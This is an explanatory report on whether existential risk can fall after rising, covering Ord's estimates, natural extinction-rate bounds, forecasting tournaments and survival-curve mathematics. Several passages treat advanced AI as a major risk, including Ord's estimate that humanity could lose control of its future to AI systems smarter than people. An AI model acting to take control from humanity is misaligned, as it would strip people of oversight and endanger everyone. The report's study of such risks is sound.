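# Whether existential risk can fall again after rising, and what survival over centuries would require

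## Existential risk and the claim that the danger is temporary

Existential risk is the probability that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what its future could have been. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, this risk came from natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. In the twentieth century people created new dangers, beginning with nuclear weapons, and many writers on the subject think these now far outweigh the natural ones. Some of them also think the danger is temporary, and that if humanity gets through this period, the risk can fall again and stay low. How long we can reasonably expect civilisation to last depends on whether they are right.

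### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's possible future. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, and a figure for it means very little without a stated period, such as a year, a century, or all time.

Suppose that existential risk this century is 10%, a number chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If the risk is also 10% in every later century, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving two centuries (0.9 × 0.9), a 35% chance of surviving ten, and about half a percent chance of surviving fifty. Its chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the risk instead disappears after this century, people alive today still face a 10% risk, but the risk over all time is 10% rather than 100%.

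The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given period, assuming humanity has survived until then. If the danger in the example never goes away, the hazard rate stays at 10% per century. Seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe will come in the tenth century is only about 4%, because humanity would first have to survive the nine centuries before it. The tenth century would be no safer than the first, so the question of whether existential risk will fall is about the hazard rate.

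### Collapse, extinction and lost prospects

People who write about the end of the world often confuse three different outcomes. In a collapse, a civilisation's states, cities and industries fail, but there are survivors, and their descendants may rebuild. Extinction leaves no survivors. In the third outcome, humanity permanently loses its prospects while plenty of people remain alive. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts two cases of this third kind as existential catastrophes: a worldwide collapse from which nobody ever recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. The dystopia is an example of lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if they eventually end. A collapse is therefore an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and the people living through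 it might have no way of knowing whether it is.

The odds that the British astronomer Martin Rees gave in 2003 show how the collapse of civilisation gets confused with human extinction. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a sceptical review of Rees's book, quotes him as saying the odds were no better than 50-50 that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. The blurb of the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), changed this to a 50-50 chance of *humanity* surviving the century, which Rees did not believe. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) correctly describes the figure as a chance of civilisational collapse, but includes it in a list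 of high estimates of existential risk.

The definitions also differ slightly over who has to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which *High risk, low reward* quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Ord's refers to humanity. If humans died out but left intelligent successors of some kind, that would not be extinction under Bostrom's wording, but this report counts it as extinction.

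### Where the claim came from

Discussions of existential risk usually start with a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

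His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything up to now would take up less than a second. A war that killed 99% of the people alive in 1984 would have left close to 50 million survivors, several times the human population before farming (about six million at most, based on a comparison in Ord). Parfit assumed that these survivors could continue human history, whereas killing them as well would end it.

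Classical utilitarians would reach this verdict because of the lost happiness. Parfit pointed out that people who care little about total happiness could reach it too if they care about science, the arts or progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements of these kinds presumably lie ahead.

Parfit wrote that history so far *may* be a tiny fraction of the whole. A war that kills everyone takes away a billion years only if humanity would otherwise have survived that long. At a steady risk of 10% per century, humanity can expect on average only nine more centuries, while a billion years is ten million centuries. So someone who thinks that risk is high and that an enormous future is at stake has to suppose that the risk will fall. Thorstad later built a formal argument on this point. Parfit himself thought the near future was special, and *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of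 the same book, opens with the claim that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the American astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) listed dangers that humans had created for themselves. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but scientists did not understand what a thermonuclear war would do to the planet as a whole until 1983. Given these delays, Sagan thought it likely that there were other self-made dangers that nobody had noticed yet, some of them perhaps worse.

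Sagan then imagined the same story playing out on many planets. Life appears, then intelligence, then technology, and the inventors realise that their knowledge can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through the "time of perils", while others perish. This story is not evidence, since Sagan said only that the progression *might* be a familiar one, and astronomers have never observed another civilisation. Nobody knows what share of civilisations get through, or whether any others exist.

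A few pages later, Sagan offered something closer to an argument, in reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott had reasoned that people alive today probably do not live at a special moment in the life of their species, and from humanity's age alone had calculated that it would last between 12 years and 8 million years more. Sagan answered that the present is plainly special, because humans have become able to destroy themselves at about the same time as they have become able to settle other worlds. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects are worse than Gott's calculation suggests, but that its long-term prospects are better if it survives the short term. This is roughly the claim that the danger is temporary, with high risk now and much lower risk for survivors, though Sagan did not predict that humanity would survive.

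Rees thought the decisive period was shorter. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) wrote that the present century seems the most crucial in the Earth's history, because people could either secure the future of life, perhaps far beyond this planet, or foreclose it. He worried most about destructive power spreading from a handful of national leaders to ordinary citizens, particularly through biotechnology. Once millions of people had that power, one person's mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He suspected that things might never get that far, since repeated smaller attacks could first make society regress, a collapse that would possibly be recoverable. Although he considered this century decisive, he did not think that every danger would pass. In the interview with Vision he said that the nuclear threat will remain for as long as the arsenals exist and people know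 how to build them.

Ord stated the idea most fully and named the dangerous period the Precipice. He dates its beginning to the explosion of the first atomic bomb in 1945, when, on his account, the threat from humanity itself first exceeded the threat from nature. The date is only a marker, because the few bombs of 1945 could not have killed everyone, and the thermonuclear weapon that he describes as holding more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War came six years later. Besides nuclear weapons, he includes climate change and two newer dangers that concern him more, engineered pathogens and AI systems that surpass people in general intelligence. He also distinguishes the Precipice from the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the environment. Geological epochs typically last for millions of years, whereas he expects the Precipice to end within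 a few centuries, either because humanity has brought the risk under control or because it has succumbed to it.

### The argument and its limits

Ord's reason for expecting the period to be short goes like this:

1. Humanity's power has grown faster than its ability to handle that power, and existential risk has become high as a result.
2. Humanity cannot survive many centuries at this level of risk.
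3. So, within a few centuries, either the risk falls to a level that humanity can live with or humanity destroys itself.

His most detailed evidence for the mismatch between power and the ability to handle it is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American leaders assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack on Cuba by conventional means. They did not know that the island held more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against an invasion fleet. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had trouble controlling his own side. One of his generals shot down an American spy plane against explicit orders. US warships were dropping depth charges around the submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, refused. He had a say only because he happened to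 be aboard that submarine.

This is strong evidence that governments can stumble towards a nuclear war that neither side wants. It is weaker evidence about existential risk. Ord calls it a large and needless exaggeration to treat the chance of nuclear war as the chance of the end of humanity, because the first must be multiplied by the chance that such a war would kill everyone or ruin civilisation for good. His claim that humanity lacks "wisdom" is also hard to assess. No one has a scale for comparing wisdom with power, and *High risk, low reward* criticises both Ord and Sagan, with some justification, for explaining little about what becoming wise would involve.

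The claim that such risk cannot continue rests on the arithmetic of the earlier example, and it is sound. *High risk, low reward* gives a simpler case: a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving to Monday, but a person who faces the same daily risk for a year is practically certain to die. How long survival is likely depends on the level of risk. At 10% per century, humanity's chance of survival drops below one half after seven centuries. At 0.1% per century that takes nearly 700 centuries, and there would be no reason to expect humanity to either reduce the risk or die out soon. Ord's "few centuries" is therefore only as well supported as the judgement that the present risk is high.

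The claim that the dangerous period must end in either falling risk or destruction also holds only for permanent catastrophes. If the main danger were a collapse from which people recover, civilisation could fall and rise again any number of times, with the dangerous period returning each time. "Destroys itself" must include a lasting dystopia as well as extinction, because otherwise the period could end in a third way.

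If all of this holds, a long future requires lower risk, but that is not a reason to expect risk to fall. A household that spends more than it earns will eventually stop, either because it economises or because it goes bankrupt, and we cannot infer which from the fact that it must stop. High risk is "temporary" in the same sense, because it ends either when people reduce it or when everybody dies.

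If anything, the reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. If risk is high because power has outgrown wisdom, it should keep growing as long as both carry on as before. Ord agrees that without a change of course, each century will be more dangerous than the last. He still thinks that humanity will probably make it, because people created these risks and so can address them. That is a fair reply to fatalism, but it shows only that risk can be reduced. Another argument is needed to show that a reduction will happen, be large enough and last.

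The stronger claim, which philosophers now call the time of perils hypothesis, is that existential risk is high at present but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives a limited period. Judging this claim requires knowing how far the risk has risen above its natural level and how good the evidence for that is. It also requires knowing how low the risk would have to go, and how soon, for humanity to last for centuries or for much longer. The hardest part is finding something that could bring the risk down that far and hold it there while people go on inventing things.

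## How far existential risk has risen, and how well this is known

To measure how far existential risk has risen, we need an estimate of natural risk to compare it with. Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and a list of known natural hazards would omit undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided both problems in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by starting from how long humans have already survived.

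### What the survival record rules out

If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping humans out each year, a species like ours would last about 10,000 years on average and would be extremely unlikely to survive for 200,000, as ours has. The true rate is therefore probably lower. To quantify this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then ask how high μ could be before humanity's survival so far would have been too unlikely.

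The answer depends on how big a coincidence we are willing to accept. With t at 200,000 years, e^(−μt) equals 10% when μ is about 1 in 87,000. At any higher rate, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting this long. If we accept a coincidence as large as one in a million, the limit is 1 in 14,000. Older starting points give tighter limits:

| Survival record | Limit at 10% | Limit at one in a million |
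|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year (1 in 870 a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (1 in 140 a century) |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (an older, disputed fossil) | 1 in 137,000 a year (1 in 1,370 a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (1 in 230 a century) |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year (1 in 8,700 a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (1 in 1,400 a century) |

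The lowest figure, 1 in 870,000 a year or about 0.01% a century, combines the longest record, that of the genus *Homo*, with the looser standard. It is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far lower. We can't be 90% sure that it is lower, however, because our confidence would also depend on how plausible each rate seemed before we looked at the record. The genus is also an unreliable guide to a single species, since every other species of *Homo* has died out, some of them probably because of our ancestors.

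### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A species that has developed science will always find that it has not gone extinct, however dangerous its world was, so our long survival may be no evidence of how high the risk has been.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors in a very dangerous world would find a short record of human survival. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, and humans have a one in a million chance each year of becoming able to do science. Nearly all species in this position die out first. The few that succeed take about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any last much longer. Their scientists would find about 1,000 years of human fossils, whereas ours find 200,000. In this model, survivorship bias loosens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, no matter how slowly science normally develops.

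The reply fails if science cannot develop early. If it always takes 195,000 years, every species that can date its fossils has a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of ours count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is below one in a hundred million. They see no reason to allow for that much luck in survival but rule out similar luck in when science develops. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This shows that the timing of culture varies considerably, but making art and advanced tools requires far less science than dating fossils.

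Other mammals provide a better check, because their fate millions of years ago has little to do with whether humans are around to do science. The highest median estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 a century. That is slightly above the 1 in 8,700 in the table and well below the looser limits from our own species' record. Known natural hazards are also consistent with a low risk. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more common, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but humans survived the worst one of the past 2 million years, 74,000 years ago.

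The result covers only dangers that are no worse today than they were for our ancestors, so it may not hold for a natural disease that aircraft can now spread. It also covers only extinction. For most of those 200,000 years people had no civilisation to lose, so their survival is no evidence about whether an eruption could ruin civilisation for good without killing everyone.

### The estimates of human-made risk

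The same method is almost useless for human-made risk. Humanity has survived for 81 years since the first atomic explosion, which implies only that the yearly risk of extinction is probably below about 1 in 35 (again at the 10% standard). A yearly risk just under that would give us about a 6% chance of surviving another century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how easily human-made risk could exceed natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. But they chose one in a thousand as an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. The probabilities needed to calculate human-made risk are usually unknown, so the published estimates are people's judgements.

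In *The Precipice*, Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the natural part at 1 in 10,000. The natural figure is based largely on how long humanity has already survived. He gave 1 in 10 to AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Changing the 20% to 2% would lower the estimate to 1%, and no data can settle which is right. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics far above that from natural ones because a weapon's designers may be trying to kill everyone, while natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host doesn't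 in itself help them do that.

*xrisk questions*, a collection of published estimates, quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are not precise or completely objective. It also notes that his 1 in 6 estimate already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future, so his figure for a world that carries on as before would be higher.

An older estimate comes from an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Participants' median best guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results cautiously, partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Expert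 opinion about the sources of risk can also change a lot. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology tied with AI as the most likely single cause of extinction in the 2008 survey, at 5%, but they are not among the four big risks that Ord reviewed in 2024.

The most careful attempt so far to estimate existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally saw the other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential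 Risks”* reports that the median final forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. It then compares the results with Ord's "16% total chance of extinction by 2100", but Ord's figure is for every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, and covers a full hundred years. Some of the gap between Ord and the forecasters is therefore a matter of definition. The figures for individual causes suggest that much of it is not:

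| Cause | 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | about 3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 19% | about 17% | 1% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is over 300 times the superforecasters'. He considers engineered pandemics about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas by the superforecasters' median estimates, nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

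### Why discussion did not bring the forecasters together

Few participants changed their minds, although they had four months and could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It would be less so if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do this more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI fitted this pattern, because their forecasts were unusually extreme for the long range but not the short range.

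That explanation is plausible, but there are more mundane ones. Several participants later complained about how much time the work took, and one had often waited more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out. The two groups also had different backgrounds, with 42% of the experts having been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a prominent concern in the effective altruism movement, so many of the experts may have joined because they already thought the danger was high.

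Forecasters could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that forecasts of this kind receive slow feedback and lack good short-term proxies.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, who gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology.

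The result is evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. It doesn't show that the experts were right about AI risk, because a mathematics competition can't test whether a very capable AI would kill everyone. Across all participants, accuracy on short-range forecasts had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk, so the check gives little reason to trust either group's extinction figure over the other's.

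A more basic worry is that such numbers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, answers were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this, which seems likely, but their errors could still be large.

### Whether the risk is still rising

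*The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, reassessed the four risks he considered largest. He thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people reduced the risk only in the first case, while the second was a discovery that the risk had never been as high as it seemed. He did not mention that the IPCC now expects severe damage at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which points towards higher risk.

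He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was nearing its end, and funding for arms-control work had collapsed. He saw mixed changes in pandemic risk. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens had continued.

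The changes in AI were also mixed. Developers had moved from game-playing agents to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text and do not pursue goals by default. Ord found this somewhat reassuring, but expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models. Governments had begun to take an interest, while the largest technology companies had started racing each other.

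Ord gave no new probabilities. He had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed that much. Nuclear risk could therefore double without changing his published figure for it, and his total would rise only from about 16.7% to 16.8%. AI and pandemics, the two risks for which he saw no clear direction of change, make up about 80% of the total.

The tournament's forecasts, reported by Clancy, hint at the longer trend. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That averages roughly 0.15% a year up to 2030, 0.34% a year from then until 2050, and 0.05% a year after that, so the annual risk rises and then drops to about a seventh of its peak. The superforecasters' figures also rise, but barely fall afterwards. The experts' forecasts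 look like a time of perils for biology, but their figures for *natural* pandemics drop after 2050 as well, so they may have expected medicine to improve, or given too little thought to the later dates. A pandemic that kills 1% of people is also very far from an existential catastrophe.

### How much of this is evidence

The evidence for a low natural extinction rate is good, and people undoubtedly have means of destruction that their ancestors lacked. Extinction would still be difficult to cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments in which humans live. But the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out at about 1 in 7,800 a year, over a hundred times the upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, from the longest survival record. Their estimate would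 have to be too high by that factor for human-made extinction risk to look as small as natural risk.

Any estimate of the present risk, whether nearer 1% or 17% a century, is a judgement, and so is any claim about its trend. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that if the risk were only 1%, the dangerous period could perhaps last a very long time.

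## How fast risk must fall for humanity to last

We can calculate how long humanity would be likely to last at any assumed level of existential risk, and use the same calculation to find how far and how quickly the risk would have to fall for humanity to have a good chance of surviving to a distant date.

### The survival formula

To find the chance of surviving a long period, we can split it into many short intervals and multiply together the chances of surviving each one. If the hazard rate at time s is δ(s), the chance of getting through a short interval ds is about 1 − δ(s)ds. Multiplying a very large number of these together gives

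S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

where S(t) is the chance that no existential catastrophe has happened by time t. The integral is the cumulative risk, meaning the hazard rate added up from now until t. It isn't a probability, and it can be greater than 1. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, a cumulative risk of 2 leaves 14%, and a cumulative risk of 5 leaves less than 1%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this formula in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and risk, to ask when humanity could survive indefinitely. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk over all future time. This chance is greater than zero if X is finite, and zero if X grows without limit. Any constant hazard rate above zero, however low, makes X grow without limit. Roughly speaking, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls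 towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

Ending technological development for good would therefore not make humanity safe. The hazard rate would stay at whatever level it had reached, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924 would not make humanity safe either. The hazard rate might be much lower, but people would then go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If that happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

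Nothing physical lasts for ever, so the infinite case is an idealisation. Over a finite period, risk does not have to keep falling if it is already low enough. At a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, the chance of catastrophe over the next trillion years would be only about 1%.

### Falling from 1 in 6

Ord estimates existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average. The typical outcome would be worse, because a small chance of surviving much longer raises the average. The chance of surviving four centuries would be less than half.

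The table compares this with four ways in which the risk could fall.

| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | practically zero | zero |
| Drops to 1 in 1,000 after this century and stays there | 83% | 75% | about 1 in 27,000 | zero |
| Falls as 1/n (1 in 6, 1 in 12, 1 in 18, ...) | 60% | 41% | 19% | zero |
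| Falls as 1/n² (1 in 6, 1 in 24, 1 in 54, ...) | 76% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Halves every century (1 in 6, 1 in 12, 1 in 24, ...) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the risk halves every century, nearly all of the danger comes early. The risks of all the centuries add up to only 1 in 3, and humanity has about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely.

A fall as 1/n looks similar at first, since it also halves the risk in the second century. By the hundredth century the risk is down to 1 in 600. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so the cumulative risk does too, and the chance of survival tends to zero, though extremely slowly. The chance halves each time the period humanity has survived on this path grows about 64-fold, and after a billion years it would still be about 6%. Someone who cares about the next million years would much prefer this path to one where the risk quickly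 drops to 1 in 1,000 and then stays there, although neither allows humanity to survive forever.

Risk does not have to fall quickly if it starts low enough. In an example from Ord's *The Precipice*, the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth with each later century. Humanity would then have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

When the fall begins also matters. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 for two centuries before the halving began, the chance of indefinite survival would drop from 70% to 49%. No later reduction could make up for the risk of those first two centuries. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the same point about smaller improvements. Permanently cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12 now, rather than in a thousand years, would make humanity about 2.6 times as likely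 to reach any date after those thousand years.

### What each horizon requires

People mean very different things by a long future. A civilisation that lasts another thousand years would outlive nearly every institution humans have created. A million years is roughly the lifetime of a mammal species, and a billion years is about as long as the Earth will remain habitable. For each of these timespans, we can work out what constant risk per century would give humanity an even chance of surviving that long.

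| Time to survive | What it stands for | Constant risk per century that gives even odds | Reduction needed from 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | Long-lived institutions | 6.7% (1 in 15) | 2.5 times |
| 1 million years | Lifetime of a mammal species | 0.007% (1 in 14,000) | 2,400 times |
| 1 billion years | Habitability of the Earth | about 7 in 100 million (1 in 14 million) | 2.4 million times |

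Even odds are a modest goal, and for a 90% chance the risk would have to be six or seven times lower again.

The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out at about 1.3% per century. Even if the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have an 88% chance of lasting another thousand years. But for humanity to have even odds of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 185 times lower.

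At this scale natural risk matters too. If it is 1 in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if people never endangered themselves. For humanity to have even odds of lasting a billion years, the natural rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower than the tightest limit from the survival record, or people would have to learn to prevent natural catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their calculation. They use "survival" to mean avoiding a catastrophe of humanity's own making, and they accept that a natural one might still end humanity.

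Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the billion-year case to criticise a well-known claim of Bostrom's. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each, and concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad argues that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it only makes sense as a reduction in the chance of catastrophe over the whole billion years. It would therefore give humanity at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, which requires a risk below about 2 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, though his formula gives 1.8.) If the risk today is 15 or 20% per century, it would have to become about 100,000 times smaller and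 stay that low for ten million centuries.

Thorstad is right that the reduction is far from small, and he also doubts that people alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now. But his calculation assumes the same risk in every century. If the risk fell steeply after this century for other reasons, a small reduction in this century's risk would add almost the same amount to the chance of lasting a billion years, and Bostrom's figure would be about right.

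### Risks that continue and risks that happen once

We cannot infer from a figure like 1 in 6 per century whether the same danger will remain in the next century. That depends partly on whether the danger is what Bostrom calls a state risk or a transition risk.

A state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear war is the standard example, because every decade that countries keep large arsenals is another opportunity for war. The forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* describes a state risk that people might create while trying to solve a problem. Governments could use geoengineering to hold down the Earth's temperature while greenhouse gases kept building up. They would then have to keep it going indefinitely, because if a war or a pandemic interrupted it, temperatures could soar.

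A transition risk is one that humanity runs once, when it develops or introduces a new technology. In their conference slides *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. Either the AI causes a catastrophe straight away or that particular danger is over.

A state risk and a transition risk can give the same chance of survival over any single period. For example, a state risk of 1% per century and a one-off transition risk of 18% both leave humanity with an 82% chance of surviving 20 centuries. But over 100 centuries, the chance stays at 82% with the transition risk and falls to 37% with the state risk, because the state risk continues every century.

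This makes a considerable difference to how to extrapolate Ord's estimate, because the largest part of it, 1 in 10, is the risk from AI. If this is entirely a transition risk that falls wholly within the present century, and the other risks are independent of it and never change, then the other risks come to about 7.4% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is then 42%, compared with 16% if the whole 1 in 6 recurs every century. Even so, 7.4% per century is too high for the long run. AI may also not be a pure transition risk, since some dangers might persist after the first such systems had been built safely.

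The two kinds of risk also call for different timing. With a state risk, it is best to leave the dangerous condition as early as possible. A transition risk of fixed size lowers humanity's long-run chance of survival equally whenever it comes, so there is no hurry, and *Survivorship curves and existential risk* suggests that people may want to postpone it forever if it doesn't reduce state risk. The choice is harder when a dangerous transition would end a state risk. If the state risk is 1% per century and the transition carries a 10% risk, waiting a century is worthwhile only if people can use the time to cut the transition risk to about 9% or less.

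Any limited number of transitions adds a finite amount to cumulative risk, but an endless series of equally dangerous inventions makes it grow without limit. If every century brought a new technology with a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the long-run result would be the same as with a state risk of 1% per century.

### When we don't know the rate

So far we have treated the hazard rate as known. If we are unsure of it, the chance of surviving a very long time can be much greater than a single best guess of the rate would suggest.

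The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. If that rate never changes, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that replies to Thorstad. The essay accepts the first number as plausible but rejects the second as much too low. It also mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If we consider rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises to 18%. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%.

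The averaged rate gives the wrong answer because the chance of long survival comes almost entirely from the possibility that the risk is low. To take a more extreme example, suppose we have 90% credence that the risk is 20% per century and 10% credence that it is only 0.01%. The expected risk in the next century is 18%, and at a known, constant 18% the chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 1 in 400 million. But humanity is almost certain to last that long in the low-risk case, which has 10% credence, so the overall chance is about 10%.

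Now suppose humanity survives for 20 centuries. If the risk had been 20% per century all along, the chance of this would be only about 1%. People living then should therefore lower their credence in the high-risk case from 90% to about 9%, which lowers their expected risk for the next century from 18% to about 2%.

The true rate was constant in both cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 civilisations have a risk of 20% per century and the other 100 have a risk of 0.01%. After 20 centuries, about 10 of the first group and practically all of the second are left. The average risk has fallen from about 18% to about 2% because most of the dangerous civilisations are gone, although none of the survivors has become safer.

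*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) studies this in general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. Ord shows that it can arise even when the hazard rate is constant, if we don't know the rate. In his words, the change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed". If we start by treating every rate between zero and some maximum as equally likely, then our estimate of the hazard rate after a long survival time t is close to 1/t.

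Estimated risk can fall even when the actual danger is growing. Ord considers hazard rates that rise as a power of time, with an unknown multiplier, and finds that the estimated rate still falls as survivors accumulate evidence that their multiplier was small. (This stops being true if the hazard rate grows exponentially.) So people a few thousand years from now could have good reason to think themselves safer than we think we are, even though the actual risk had risen every century.

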